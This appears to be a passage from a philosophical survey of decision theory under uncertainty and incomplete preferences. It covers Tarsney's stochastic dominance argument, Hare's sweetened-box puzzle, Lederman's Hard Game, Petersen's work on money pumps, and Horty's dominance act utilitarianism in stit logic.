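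This condition is hard to meet at extreme values. It fails if *W* has a lowest possible value, because doing nothing would guarantee at least that much and the gamble would not. A bell curve of any width also fails the condition, because far below its peak the density rises so steeply that the narrow interval above *x* is more likely than the wide one below it. Tarsney therefore assumes "large tails", meaning that the density never rises or falls faster than some fixed proportional rate. The Laplace distribution has large tails because its density shrinks by the same proportion with each equal step away from the peak. If it shrinks by a factor of about 2.7 every *s* lives, the gamble dominates whenever *s* is greater than about 2.1.

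His Sufficiency Theorem extends this to other pairs of acts. The first act may be more likely to reach some payoff levels, while the second is more likely to reach others. The first act's upside is the sum of its advantages in probability over all levels, and its downside is the sum of the second act's advantages. For the gamble, the upside is 0.5 × 2 = 1 and the downside is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5, a ratio of 2. Under the theorem, the first act dominates if this ratio exceeds the largest factor by which the density of *W* changes over a distance equal to the gap between the best and worst payoffs. The upside minus the downside is the difference in expected value, so the ratio is above 1 whenever the first act has the higher expected value. Stretching out a large-tailed background brings the largest factor down towards 1, so any act with a higher expected value dominates with enough uncertainty about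 the rest of the world.

A tiny chance of vast value needs much more background uncertainty to dominate a sure gain. Suppose one act is certain to gain one life, while a long shot has probability *p* of an enormous gain and otherwise achieves nothing. The sure gain lifts the total to at least *x* whenever *W* is short of *x* by one life or less. The long shot can't raise the chance of reaching *x* by more than *p*, so it dominates only if every interval one life wide has a probability of at most *p* of containing *W*. If *p* is 10<sup>−30</sup>, the agent's uncertainty must be spread over at least 10<sup>30</sup> lives. With less uncertainty, she may choose either act. Tarsney's Necessity Theorem gives a condition of this kind for any pair of acts.

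Whether this protects her from long shots depends on how uncertain she is. Suppose her background uncertainty follows a Laplace distribution with *s* equal to 10<sup>40</sup> lives, which is not absurd for someone who takes Bostrom's estimate seriously. A 10<sup>−30</sup> chance of creating 10<sup>52</sup> lives then stochastically dominates saving a million people for certain. Tarsney's theory would require her to take the long shot, as expected value theory does.

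The reliance on tails is also uncomfortable, because two distributions for *W* could agree almost perfectly and differ only in whether they allow some absurdly low total, yet the gamble might dominate under one and not the other. Hardly any evidence bears on probabilities that small. The theory also doesn't help an agent who lacks exact probabilities, or one who cares about the difference she makes instead of the total. The second agent could still choose to save 10 lives with probability 0.51 over 1,000 with probability 0.5, which is the kind of choice Tarsney set out to exclude.

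He acknowledges that it seems odd for distant, unaffected value to determine what an agent should do. This is easier to accept than the dependence on tails, because an agent who cares about the total is choosing between probability distributions for the total, which includes the distant value. Even someone who rejects the theory can accept the theorems as a reason to take gambles with higher expected value in ordinary cases.

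### A dollar in one of two boxes

So far, the agent could rank all the outcomes. Now suppose she is choosing between a career as a lawyer and one as a poet. Law pays better, poetry would be more fulfilling, and she has no settled way of weighing pay against fulfillment. The two careers are incomparable for her, and adding a dollar to either salary would not change that.

In 2010, the philosopher Caspar Hare built a puzzle on preferences like these. Bales, Cohen and Handfield quote and discuss it in *Decision theory for agents with incomplete preferences*. Items A and B are incomparable, and adding a dollar to either leaves them incomparable. A coin toss decides which item goes in the left box and which in the right. You can't see into the boxes, but you know that the right one also contains a dollar. You may take one box. A+ and B+ stand for A and B with the dollar.

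| | A is in the right box | B is in the right box |
|---|---|---|
| Take the right box | A+ | B+ |
| Take the left box | B | A |

The right box stochastically dominates the left. Both boxes give you the same chance of something at least as good as A, and the same chance of something at least as good as B, but only the right box gives you a chance of something at least as good as A+ or B+. Must you take the right box, even though you know that, whatever the coin did, you don't prefer what is in it to what is in the left one?

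Hare gave arguments on both sides but leaned towards saying that you must take the right-hand box, because the dollar is a reason to take it and you know of no reason to take the other. He also compared the puzzle with a simpler one, in which a single box contains A or B and you can take it with or without a dollar. There you obviously must take the dollar, and the chances of each outcome are the same as in the two-box case.

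His theory, prospectism, fills in the missing preferences in every coherent way and gives each completed ranking utilities. An act is permissible if it has the highest expected utility on at least one completion. This resembles E-admissibility, with a set of utility functions in place of a set of probabilities. However we compare A with B, the right box has the higher expected utility, because

$$0.5\,u(A^+) + 0.5\,u(B^+) > 0.5\,u(A) + 0.5\,u(B)$$

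Bales and colleagues reply that you may take either box. They defend a principle they call Competitiveness, which permits an act if in every state its outcome is no worse than the outcome of any alternative. The left box meets this condition. Lederman lists the philosopher Wlodek Rabinowicz's "complementary dominance" as a closely related principle, but also counts Rabinowicz among those who have given arguments for taking the sweetened option.

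Bales and colleagues object to the argument from reasons. You prefer an extra dollar only if other things are equal, they argue, and you know that they won't be. In their example, a charity tosses a coin to decide which of two boxes gets a voucher for a formal clothes shop and which gets one for a casual clothes shop. It adds a dollar to the right-hand box and, if the coin lands heads, a suit to each box.

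| | Heads | Tails |
|---|---|---|
| Right box | Formal voucher, suit, dollar | Casual voucher, dollar |
| Left box | Casual voucher, suit | Formal voucher |

The casual voucher and a suit would together give you clothes for every occasion, so you would much prefer that combination to anything involving the formal voucher. You should therefore take the left box. But if you list your reasons item by item, both boxes offer the same chance of each voucher and of the suit, and only the right box has the dollar.

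This is a good objection to counting reasons item by item when the items affect each other's value, but not to stochastic dominance, because the left box has a 50% chance of the best combination and the right box has none. In Hare's original case, the dollar adds the same small benefit to whichever item it comes with.

Bales and colleagues also object to Hare's comparison with the single box. If a die decides the contents and A goes in the single box only on a six, you still have to take the dollar. But if there are two boxes and A goes in the right-hand one only on a six, prospectism lets you take the left, because on some completions A is so much better than B that a 5/6 chance of A outweighs the dollar. They find it surprising that the requirement to take the dollar depends on an exact balance of chances. It seems less surprising given that the left box offers a better chance of A with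 the die but has no advantage with the coin.

### Deferring to a better-informed self

The strongest argument for permission is that you would not prefer the right box if you could see into both. It seems odd that rationality could require a preference you know you would lose if you learned the facts.

Francis and Gustafsson answer that you can't always adopt the attitudes of your better-informed self. Suppose one gamble gives you A+ on heads and A on tails, and another gives you A on heads and A+ on tails. You should be indifferent between them now, although you wouldn't be once you knew how the coin had landed. So a defender of permission has to explain why you may defer to your better-informed self when it lacks a preference, but not when it lacks indifference.

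A defender could say that choices between gambles matter only because of their outcomes, so a state in which you prefer neither outcome should count as neutral. Francis and Gustafsson show that this leads to a cycle. Three gambles over three equally probable states illustrate it.

| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| *G* | A+ | B | A |
| *H* | A | A+ | B |
| *K* | B | A | A+ |

In the first state, *G* has a better outcome than *H*, and in the other two their outcomes are incomparable. If those two states are neutral, you should prefer *G* to *H*. By the same reasoning, you should prefer *H* to *K* and *K* to *G*. But all three gambles offer the same chances of the same outcomes.

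Competitiveness avoids the cycle because it permits acts but never requires them. Bales and colleagues are also sympathetic to a stronger version, which requires you to choose an act that is never worse over one that is sometimes worse. That version requires you to choose *G* over *H*, *H* over *K*, and *K* over *G*.

Francis and Gustafsson think it is better to look at the considerations that make outcomes good. In the career version of Hare's case, the fulfilment of being a poet favours one gamble if the coin lands heads and the other if it lands tails, and these effects balance. Salary balances in the same way, except that one gamble always pays a dollar more. So once both things you care about are taken into account, they favour the gamble with the extra dollar overall. Francis and Gustafsson credit similar reasoning to Hare and to the philosopher Ryan Doody.

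### An argument from the sure-thing principle

Francis and Gustafsson also argue for taking the sweetened option without assuming that only chances matter. They start from the transitivity of preferences and a version of the sure-thing principle, on which you can ignore any state in which two gambles have the same outcome.

An agent is coin-flip indifferent between two outcomes if she doesn't care which she gets on heads and which on tails. Suppose she is coin-flip indifferent between X and Y, and between Y and Z. The table has three equally probable states.

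| | State 1 | State 2 | State 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gamble 1 | X | Z | Y |
| Gamble 2 | Y | Z | X |
| Gamble 3 | Z | Y | X |
| Gamble 4 | Z | X | Y |

1. Gambles 1 and 2 both yield Z in state 2, so we can ignore that state. What remains is a swap of X and Y, so she is indifferent between these gambles.
2. Gambles 2 and 3 both yield X in state 3. What remains is a swap of Y and Z, so she is indifferent again.
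3. Gambles 3 and 4 both yield Z in state 1, and differ only by a swap of X and Y.
4. By transitivity, she is indifferent between gambles 1 and 4. Both yield Y in state 3, and what remains is a swap of X and Z. So she is coin-flip indifferent between X and Z.

Let X be an apple and Z an orange, which are incomparable for her, and let Y be poison, which is worse than either in every way. Surely she doesn't care whether a fair coin gives her the apple on heads and the poison on tails or the other way round. The same goes for the orange and the poison. By the result above, she is coin-flip indifferent between the apple and the orange.

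In Hare's case, swapping the contents of the left box between the two states makes no difference to the chooser. After the swap, the right box is better by a dollar in both states, so she prefers it by ordinary dominance. By transitivity, she must also prefer the right box to the original left one.

A defender of permission could object that the argument assumes what is in dispute, that an agent should care about the chances of outcomes and not about the states in which they occur. But the argument assumes this only for outcomes that the agent can rank, where almost everyone accepts it. To reject the conclusion, the defender has to give up transitivity or the sure-thing principle, or care whether she is poisoned when the coin lands heads or when it lands tails. Competitiveness doesn't seem well enough supported to justify any of these.

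### Marbles and matchsticks

Even if you must take the sweetened box, incomparable outcomes raise another problem. Lederman (2023), in *Of marbles and matchsticks*, describes Mira, who always wants more marbles and more matchsticks but often has no preference about trading one for the other. For example, she has no preference between keeping what she has and gaining four of one while losing two of the other. Within each kind, she values every additional item equally and is neutral about risk, so when only marbles or only matchsticks are at stake, she is indifferent between a gamble and its average yield.

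Even these simple preferences conflict with Competitiveness. Suppose that in one gamble Mira loses four matchsticks on heads and gains four on tails, for an average gain of zero. In another, she loses two marbles on heads and gains four on tails, for an average gain of one marble. She should prefer the second gamble. But compared with the first, it leaves her with four more matchsticks and two fewer marbles on heads, and four fewer matchsticks and four more marbles on tails. She plausibly has no preference between the two outcomes in either state, so Competitiveness permits her to choose the first gamble.

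Hare's own theory of permission, which he called deferentialism but did not endorse in the end, does worse. Lederman shows that it would let Mira refuse a coin toss in which she wins 100 matchsticks on heads and loses one on tails.

The main puzzle is a coin toss called the Hard Game.

| | Matchsticks | Marbles |
|---|---|---|
| Heads | +4 | −2 |
| Tails | −2 | +4 |

On average, Mira gains one matchstick and one marble, and she would prefer that gain to what she has. But she doesn't prefer either of the prizes she might receive to what she has. Under the principle Lederman calls Negative Dominance, an agent who prefers one gamble to another must prefer some possible outcome of the first to some possible outcome of the second. This implies that Mira should not prefer to play.

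Negative Dominance conflicts with Independence, a standard axiom of expected utility theory. Under Independence, mixing two gambles with the same chance of the same third gamble never changes whether Mira prefers one to the other or is indifferent between them. So if part of a gamble is replaced with something she finds equally good, she is indifferent between the original gamble and the new one. Each prize can be written as (matchsticks, marbles), where (0, 0) is what she has now.

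1. A coin toss between (4, 0) and (−4, 0) involves only matchsticks and averages zero, so Mira is indifferent between it and (0, 0). The same is true of a toss between (0, 4) and (0, −4). By Independence, she is indifferent between (0, 0) and a roll of a four-sided die that yields each of these four prizes with equal probability.
2. Improve two of the prizes. Add four marbles to (−4, 0), giving (−4, 4), and four matchsticks to (0, −4), giving (4, −4). Mira prefers the improved die roll to the original one, and so to (0, 0).
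3. Two of the improved die roll's prizes, (−4, 4) and (0, 4), contain the same number of marbles. A coin toss between them is exactly as good for her as (−2, 4). The other two, (4, 0) and (4, −4), contain the same number of matchsticks, and a toss between them is exactly as good as (4, −2).
4. By Independence, the improved die roll is therefore exactly as good as a coin toss between (−2, 4) and (4, −2). That is the Hard Game, so Mira must prefer it to (0, 0).

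The conclusion contradicts Negative Dominance, because Mira prefers neither (−2, 4) nor (4, −2) to (0, 0). A companion paper, *Incompleteness, Independence, and Negative Dominance* (Lederman 2023), proves that the conflict does not depend on these particular tastes. The conflict remains if Mira will accept some trades between marbles and matchsticks, as long as there are trades in each direction that she cannot rank against keeping what she has. It also remains if each extra marble matters less to her than the last, or if she dislikes risk.

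Rejecting Negative Dominance has odd results. Offered a free choice between (0, 0), (−2, 4) and (4, −2), Mira has no preference. But if a coin toss decides between the last two, she must prefer the toss to (0, 0), even though she has no interest in coin tosses for their own sake. She may even have to prefer a gamble that is never better than the alternative and is probably worse. Suppose she can have one matchstick and one marble for certain, or a gamble with a 60% chance of nothing and a 20% chance each of (9, −3) and (−3, 9). The gamble is worse if it yields nothing and incomparable otherwise, but its average yield is (1.2, 1.2). Doody had argued on other grounds that people who accept incomplete preferences must give up the rule against such choices.

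Francis and Gustafsson think we should reject Negative Dominance anyway. They imagine choosing between a job with a salary of $160,000 and 35 days of holiday, and a coin toss between $100,000 with 55 days and $200,000 with 5 days. The coin toss averages $150,000 and 30 days. You might be unable to rank the first job against either outcome of the toss. You could still reasonably prefer it to the toss, because it offers more money and more holiday than the toss does on average, and you care about both.

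This answers the objection that such a preference would be baseless, but it doesn't show that Mira should look at the average, which she will never receive. The Hard Game has the same average yield as a toss between (4, 4) and (−2, −2), but Lederman thinks the difference between them could matter, because in the Hard Game Mira gains one thing only by losing the other.

Someone who keeps Negative Dominance must restrict Independence. Lederman proves that they can do this without giving up stochastic dominance. On his alternative theory, Mira values a gamble at its average yield only when she can rank all its prizes against each other. She must therefore take the sweetened box in Hare's case, but she need not play the Hard Game. It is hard to explain why Independence fails. It most likely fails at the final step, where Mira would have to care about replacing a coin toss with a prize she considers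 exactly as good.

Lederman doesn't choose between the two principles. One could also avoid the puzzle by holding that rational preferences are always complete, but he doubts that the puzzle is strong evidence for this. If Mira knows that neither of two lives is better than the other, it is hard to see why rationality would require her to prefer one or be exactly indifferent.

### Can incomplete preferences lead to a sure loss?

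A more familiar argument for complete preferences is that an agent without them can lose out over a sequence of choices. Gustafsson (2022), in *Money-Pump Arguments*, explains the basic idea using the example of someone who prefers A to B, B to C, and C to A. If she starts with A, she will trade it for C, trade C for B, and then pay to get A back, so she ends up with A again but less money.

Incomplete preferences can lead to a similar result. Suppose B is incomparable both to A and to A−, which is A minus a dollar. An agent who has A may swap it for B and then swap B for A−, since she doesn't prefer what she gives up in either trade. She ends up a dollar poorer than if she had kept A. Like Elga's Sally when she rejects both bets, she never chooses an option worse than another available at the time.

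But she could also have kept A, or stayed with B, without going against her preferences. The person with cyclic preferences had no such option. Petersen uses this distinction in *Invulnerable Incomplete Preferences* to separate two kinds of money pump. In a forcing money pump, the agent's preferences require her to accept a sure loss, while in a non-forcing one they only permit it.

Petersen first proves that forcing money pumps can't work against a broad class of agents with incomplete preferences, at least when there is no uncertainty. The proof covers agents whose preferences don't form a cycle containing a strict preference, and who never choose an option that is worse than another available one, or that they consider exactly as good as one of these worse options. They don't need to plan ahead. Gustafsson offers money pumps against incomplete preferences, but Francis and Gustafsson note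 that these need more assumptions than the best ones against cyclic preferences.

To deal with non-forcing money pumps, Petersen adds a rule for breaking deadlocks. At each choice, the agent picks from the plans still acceptable to her one that was not worse than any other plan available to her at an earlier stage. After swapping A for B, she may keep B, but she may not accept A−, because keeping A was a better plan. The rule never requires her to choose an option she likes less than another available one.

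The theorems show that this rule prevents avoidable losses under several accounts of how a person should plan.

- If she picks the best plan at each stage without predicting her later choices, she never ends up with an outcome worse than another she could have secured. This extends to uncertainty, provided that the probability of an event doesn't depend on what she plans to do after it.
- If she works backwards from her predicted later choices, that condition is unnecessary. The new rule matters here, because Petersen also proves that working backwards without it does not always prevent such losses.
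- If she simply commits to a plan at the start and carries it out, she avoids such losses by construction.

When an agent faces uncertainty, avoiding a loss means following a plan that was not worse than any other when she assessed it in advance, even if she turns out to be unlucky.

An agent who follows the rule has to remember what she gave up. If she traded A for B, she may not now swap B for A−, but someone with the same preferences who started with B and never had A may. Elga would object, as he did about Sally and her counterpart, that what is rational for one must be rational for the other. The objection is weaker here than it may seem, because both people may keep B. Under the rule, an agent uses her past choices only to decide between options that her preferences leave open, and she has a reason to do so if she wants to avoid wasting money.

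A different worry is that the rule saves her from losses by making her preferences complete in practice, since once she has chosen a plan, she follows it as if she preferred it. Petersen answers by comparing her to a mule that can't rank hay against water. Once the mule starts walking towards the hay, we can predict where it will end up, but we can't conclude that it prefers hay, because it could equally have walked towards the water. Petersen is right about preferences, but the answer is less reassuring to anyone who cares mainly about what the agent will do after she has picked a plan. The worry matters for proposals to use incomplete preferences to make AI systems accept being shut down.

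Petersen also considers agents who face choices they had never thought of, assuming no chance events occur along the way. If these choices involve no new outcomes, the agent's past decisions never settle a comparison that her preferences left open. If they do involve new outcomes, her past decisions may settle some comparisons, but the number of mutually incomparable options permanently limits how many. There are always some sets of options from which she may choose any member, regardless of her past choices.

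## Dominance act utilitarianism

The rules so far are for choosing given what an agent values. Horty used dominance instead to define what an agent morally ought to do while the future is still open. He proposed this theory, which he calls dominance act utilitarianism, in his 1996 article and expanded it in a 2001 book, *Agency and Deontic Logic* (deontic logic is the logic of obligation and permission). In the theory, every complete course of events has a numerical value, so any two can be compared. Acts can still be incomparable, because no agent can choose exactly which course events will take.

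### Moments, histories and acts

Horty's picture of time comes from the logician Arthur Prior, and Richmond Thomason and Nuel Belnap developed it. A moment is roughly the state of the whole world at an instant. Moments form a tree in which each moment has a single past but may have several possible futures. A history is one complete path through the tree.

Suppose Ana faces her original choice and Ben chooses at the same moment. To keep the example small, we can assume that only one history follows from each combination of their choices.

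| | Ben takes the valley road | Ben takes the hill road |
|---|---|---|
| Wait for Ben | *h*₁: 10 | *h*₂: 0 |
| Take the bus | *h*₃: 6 | *h*₄: 6 |
| Post the box | *h*₅: 2 | *h*₆: 2 |

At this moment it is neither true nor false that the box will arrive this morning. Horty therefore evaluates sentences at a moment in a history. "The box arrives this morning" is now true in *h*₁ and false in *h*₂. A sentence is settled at a moment if it is true in every history that passes through that moment. "The box arrives within two days" is settled now, since the box arrives by then in all six histories.

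An act is the set of histories that remain possible once the agent performs it. For Ana, waiting is {*h*₁, *h*₂}, the bus is {*h*₃, *h*₄} and the post is {*h*₅, *h*₆}. These sets form a partition, meaning that every history belongs to exactly one of them. Ben's acts partition the same six histories into {*h*₁, *h*₃, *h*₅} and {*h*₂, *h*₄, *h*₆}. Ana can narrow the future down to a row, but a single history depends on both agents' acts.

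Horty places two constraints on these partitions:

- **No choice between undivided histories.** If two histories separate only at some later moment, no act available now can include one and exclude the other. By boarding the bus, Ana can't choose between a future in which she catches a cold next week and one in which she doesn't.
- **Independence of agents.** Every combination of acts by different agents is compatible with at least one history, so no cell of the table is empty.

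Independence in this sense is a weak requirement. It would be strange if Ana's boarding a bus made it impossible for Ben to turn left at the same instant. Dominance reasoning requires the stronger condition that Ben would still have taken the same road if Ana had acted differently. Horty thinks simultaneous choices satisfy this condition too.

### Seeing to it that

Belnap and his colleagues analysed agency with the phrase "sees to it that", which logicians shorten to "stit". An agent sees to it that A if her act guarantees A, meaning that A is true in every history the act contains. If Ana takes the bus, she sees to it that the box arrives today. If she waits and Ben turns up, the box also arrives today, but she has not seen to it, because *h*₂ was compatible with her waiting. An agent *can* see to it that A if at least one of her acts guarantees A.

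Shea-Blymyer and Abbas (2021), in *Algorithmic Ethics*, use a self-driving car to explain why a logic of obligation needs to distinguish four claims: that the car will change lanes, that it can, that it sees to it that it does, and that it ought to. The first claim may be true only because the car is about to hit a slippery patch.

On this definition, Ana also sees to it that the box arrives within two days, whatever she does. Horty's second version, the "deliberative" one, rules this out by requiring that A was not already settled. The philosopher Paul McNamara, in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, objects that this version requires too much. His example is John Locke's prisoner, who willingly stays in a room without knowing that the door is locked. Someone who deliberates may have to believe that she has an alternative, but it is contentious whether she must actually have one. Each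 version can be defined from the other, so Horty mostly uses the simpler one.

### From values to obligations

The value of a history is a single number, the same for every agent and at every moment. Horty leaves open what it measures. His suggestions, quoted in *A Deontic Stit Logic Based on Beliefs and Expected Utility* (Ramírez Abarca and Broersen, 2021), include the total utility of all agents, their average utility, and a figure that also depends on how utility is distributed among them.

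The theory gets from these numbers to obligations in five steps.

1. **Order sets of histories.** Horty uses the every-member order, the more cautious of the two orders on sets discussed earlier:

$$X \le Y \iff Value(h) \le Value(h') \ \text{ for all } h \in X \text{ and } h' \in Y$$

2. **Define the states.** The states an agent faces are the joint choices open to all the other agents. Ana faces two, because Ben has two roads.
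3. **Compare acts within each state.** If *K* and *K′* are acts, *K′* weakly dominates *K* when

$$K \cap S \le K' \cap S \ \text{ for every state } S$$

   It dominates *K* if, in addition, *K* does not weakly dominate *K′*.

4. **Find the optimal acts.** An act is optimal, and therefore right, if no available act dominates it.
5. **Read off the obligations.** The agent ought to see to it that A if every optimal act guarantees A.

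In Ana's case, the bus dominates the post, while waiting and the bus are both optimal. She ought to see to it that she doesn't post the box, because she doesn't post it in any of *h*₁ to *h*₄. It is not the case that she ought to see to it that the box arrives today, because it doesn't arrive today in *h*₂. Waiting counts as optimal even though it might lead to the worst history in the table.

Horty shows that the theory would miss some comparisons if it skipped the states and applied the first step directly to whole acts. Suppose Ana can choose between an express bus and a local one, both of which use the valley road. If Ben takes that road too, his slow truck will hold up whichever bus she is on.

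| | Ben takes the hill road | Ben takes the valley road |
|---|---|---|
| Express bus | 10 | 4 |
| Local bus | 5 | 0 |

The theory needs step 2 because comparing whole sets would miss that the express dominates. The sets {10, 4} and {5, 0} are incomparable because 4 is less than 5, but the 4 and the 5 belong to different choices by Ben. When each of his choices is considered separately, the express is better by 5 in one state and by 4 in the other.

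An agent with infinitely many acts may have no optimal ones. Horty's general definition allows for this: an agent ought to see to it that A if every act that fails to guarantee A is dominated by an act that does, and every act at least as good as that dominating act also guarantees A. In Savage's example of someone free to choose any income below $100,000, every choice is dominated, but she still ought to see to it that she gets more than $50,000.

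When the number of acts is finite, some act is always optimal. It follows that an agent is never obligated both to see to it that A and to see to it that not-A, since no act could guarantee both. She also never has an obligation she can't fulfil, because any optimal act will fulfil it. Van Berkel and Lyon (2026), in *The Varieties of Ought-implies-Can and Deontic STIT Logic*, distinguish ten readings of the principle that "ought" implies "can", and Horty's theory satisfies the one on which "can" means having an act that guarantees the result. They point out that this reading permits empty obligations, for example that Ana ought to see to it that the box arrives within two days, and that two plus two is four. These are harmless, and could be removed by requiring that an obligation can go unmet. A much stronger requirement, which Van Berkel and Lyon call control, is that the agent must also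 be able to guarantee the opposite.

### The gambling problem

An older idea, associated with the philosophers Alexius Meinong and Roderick Chisholm, is that an agent ought to do something if and only if it ought to be that she does it. If this were right, most of this machinery would be unnecessary. On Horty's simple account of what ought to be, it ought to be that A if A is true in all the best histories that are still possible.

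In his counterexample, an agent can either keep her $5 or bet it. If she bets, she ends up with either $10 or nothing, and she can't influence which. Suppose only the money matters.

| | Bet would win | Bet would lose |
|---|---|---|
| Gamble | 10 | 0 |
| Keep the $5 | 5 | 5 |

In the best history the agent gambles and wins, so it ought to be that she gambles. On the Meinong–Chisholm view, she therefore ought to gamble. That seems plainly wrong, because she can choose whether to gamble but not whether she wins. Bartha (2002), in a review of *Agency and Deontic Logic*, adds that "it ought to be that she gambles" would hold whatever the probabilities were, even if the chance of winning were one in a million.

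Horty's theory avoids this result. Neither gambling nor keeping the money dominates the other, so both acts are right and she has no obligation either way. That is a reasonable answer when she has no information about the odds.

If the theory is utilitarian, the bookmaker's money in the example should count too, and Bartha notes that every outcome then has the same total. A different example easily fixes this, and Bartha suggests a decision about whether to allow research that might bring cheap energy for everybody or might cause a nuclear disaster. But the oversight reflects a more serious problem. Giving each history a single value leaves no room for conflicts between what is good for one agent and what is good for all. Bartha would let the evaluation vary between agents and allow it to be incomplete.

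McNamara questions Horty's logic of "ought to be", which implies that anything necessary for what ought to be also ought to be. So if it ought to be that the agent wins, it ought to be that she gambles. Many philosophers reject this principle because it leads to paradoxes. Horty's account also implies that whatever ought to be is still possible. But even if it is settled that some children will die of starvation, it ought not to be so. If Horty is wrong about what ought to be, the bet is no longer a clear counterexample to Meinong and Chisholm. That would weaken his case for a separate theory of what agents ought to do, but not the theory itself, since none of its five steps refers to what ought to be.

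### Chance and unequal histories

It made no difference in the bet whether chance or another person decided who won, but it does in other cases, because the states include only the choices of other agents. Suppose that a random rockfall, instead of Ben's truck, may hold up the two buses. The express is still worth 10 or 4, and the local 5 or 0. No other agent has a choice, so there is only one state, and the theory compares {10, 4} with {5, 0} as whole sets. Neither is at least as good as the other. Ana therefore has no obligation to take the express, although she had one when Ben's truck might delay it and the tables for the two cases would look the same.

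Horty offered his definition of the states as a first approximation and recognised that it leaves out natural events and the later choices of other agents. A simple remedy for the rockfall is to treat it as one more agent with two "choices". The states are then a clear road and a blocked one, and the express dominates again. This works for any chance event that would turn out the same way whatever the agent did.

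Dominance reasoning does not work if the agent's own act starts the chance process. If a coin is tossed only when Ana accepts a bet, the histories in which she declines contain no toss by which to divide them, and anyone who shares Hájek's doubts will deny that there is a fact about how the coin would have landed. Some probabilities would help here. If she knows that the coin is fair and that betting brings at least 9 on heads and at least 2 on tails, the bet's expected value is at least 5.5, which is more than a certain 5, even though the exact values of the histories remain open. This repair uses only the odds of coins and dice, which are much less controversial than the odds of what a person will do.

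McNamara points out that the order on sets is odd because a set of histories is as good as itself only if all its members have equal value. For example, the set {10, 4} is not as good as itself, because 4 is less than 10. He asks whether the openness of the future should imply that some acts are not as good as themselves.

The literal problem is easy to fix by stipulating that every act is as good as itself. Two different acts never share a history, so the stipulation changes no comparison between them and leaves the optimal acts the same. But the underlying problem remains. If chance alone decides between the histories within each act, the every-member order does not rank {11, 5} above {10, 4}, even though {11, 5} has the better worst case and the better best case. The order requires every history in one act to be at least as good as every history in the other, which is rarely true when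 the future is open. The extremes order would rank {11, 5} higher, and so would stochastic dominance if the better history had the same chance in each act.

How rarely one option dominates another depends on what the values include. A history continues through everything that happens after the box arrives, so each cell of Ana's first table should contain an enormous number of histories, some wonderful and some terrible. If their values reflect all of that, the bus no longer dominates the post, because some history in which she takes the bus is worse than some history in which she posts the box. The bus dominated in the table only because each cell had a single number. Anyone who applies the theory has to justify using one number per cell, perhaps by valuing only the part of the future that the choice is about.

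### Too few obligations

The most damaging objection concerns what other people might do, not chance, and it arises even when each cell contains only one number. McNamara imagines that he is obligated to be somewhere and can get there only by driving. At every crossing on the way, another driver could run a red light and kill him. With illustrative values, his choice looks like this.

| | Other drivers stop at the lights | Someone runs a light |
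|---|---|---|
| Drive | 10 | −100 |
| Stay at home | 0 | 0 |

Driving is worse in the second column, so it does not dominate staying at home. Both acts are optimal, so he has no obligation to keep the appointment. The result would be the same even if nobody had run a light there for fifty years, because it depends only on whether somebody could. Other people are nearly always able to spoil what we do, so McNamara concludes that there are far too few dominance obligations.

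Even if driving were the only optimal act, it would not guarantee that he arrives, so the theory would imply that he ought to set off, but not that he ought to see to it that he keeps the appointment. The demand for a guarantee also causes trouble for the analysis of agency. Suppose someone aims a gun at you, fires, and hits you. If a random gust of wind could have blown the bullet off course, no act of the shooter guaranteed that you would be hit, so the shooter did not see to it that you were. McNamara says this "smacks of getting away with murder". By the same standard, Fred can't see to it that he and Ginger dance together, because she could refuse, although he might well bring it about by asking her.

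The theory handles prohibitions better. In the shooting case, if nothing else is at stake, holding fire leads to an outcome of value 0, while firing leads either to a death or, if the wind deflects the bullet, to 0. Holding fire therefore dominates, and it also guarantees that the shooter's bullet doesn't hit you. So the theory implies that the shooter ought not to fire, even though on this theory we can't say afterwards that the shooter saw to the injury. It tends not to imply obligations to achieve something that depends on other people's cooperation or restraint, and these make up a large share of the obligations that matter in daily life.

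Horty accepts such a weak theory because he thinks probabilities for outcomes, particularly outcomes that depend on what people choose, are often unavailable or meaningless. In a later paper, he acknowledges that many writers in the tradition of Ramsey and Savage think an agent can always represent her uncertainty by a probability measure, but he also points to a tradition of resistance to this view, which includes a classic 1961 article by Daniel Ellsberg.

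McNamara accepts that Horty may be right about what would be reasonable for someone who knew only what the model contains. But he objects that people in ordinary situations know more than that, and rely either on something in addition to dominance or on something else altogether. He doesn't claim that we should all calculate expected values, and he has no numerical probabilities for the other drivers either. His objection seems right, because Horty's good reason for refusing to put an exact number on the chance that a stranger will run a red light doesn't justify ignoring the difference between what strangers almost always do and what they almost never do.

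One way to get more obligations without probabilities is to use maximin, the rule of choosing the act with the best worst outcome, whenever neither of two acts dominates the other. This keeps every obligation in Horty's theory and adds new ones, but the new ones are wrong. McNamara, for example, would have an obligation to stay at home, because the worst outcome of driving is a fatal crash.

### Trusting other agents

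A more promising suggestion is that agents may rely on each other to behave well. Bentzen (2011), in *Deontic Reasoning with Incomplete Trust*, describes a victim who is being held up by an attacker and must decide whether to resist. A hero nearby must decide whether to help. Each outcome has a value from 1 (worst) to 4 (best).

| | Hero helps | Hero does not help |
|---|---|---|
| Victim resists | 4 | 1 |
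| Victim does not resist | 3 | 2 |

If the hero helps and the victim resists, nobody gets hurt. If the victim resists alone, the attacker tortures him to death. On Horty's theory, the hero ought to help, because helping is better whatever the victim does, but the victim has no obligation. Bentzen lets the victim trust the hero not to choose a dominated act. This rules out the case in which the hero doesn't help, so the victim ought to resist.

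Chains of trust can be longer. For example, a doctor has to fetch medicine from a distant town, and a guide has to decide whether to join her.

| | Guide comes | Guide stays at home |
|---|---|---|
| Doctor walks | 5 | 4 |
| Doctor goes by boat | 6 | 3 |
| Doctor stays at home | 1 | 2 |

At first, the only dominated option is for the doctor to stay at home. If the guide trusts her, he can ignore that row, and then he ought to come. If the doctor trusts the guide, and trusts him to trust her, she can ignore the column in which he stays at home, and then she ought to take the boat.

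The method is the iterated elimination of dominated acts, applied to values that all the agents share. In each round, Bentzen removes every agent's dominated acts at the same time, so the order of removal can't affect the result. With finitely many acts, the process stops after a finite number of rounds. More trust can add obligations but never cancels one, and an agent can always do what she ought to do.

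Whether this helps McNamara depends on whether the other drivers gain anything by running the lights. In the driving table, stopping at the lights is better than running them if he drives and exactly as good if he stays at home, so running them is dominated. If he trusts the others not to run them, driving dominates staying at home and he is again obligated to drive. But suppose that running a light at an empty crossing saves somebody a minute, which is worth 1. Running it is then better than stopping if McNamara stays at home, so it is no longer dominated. This kind of trust doesn't exclude it, so he no longer has the obligation to drive that seemed obvious.

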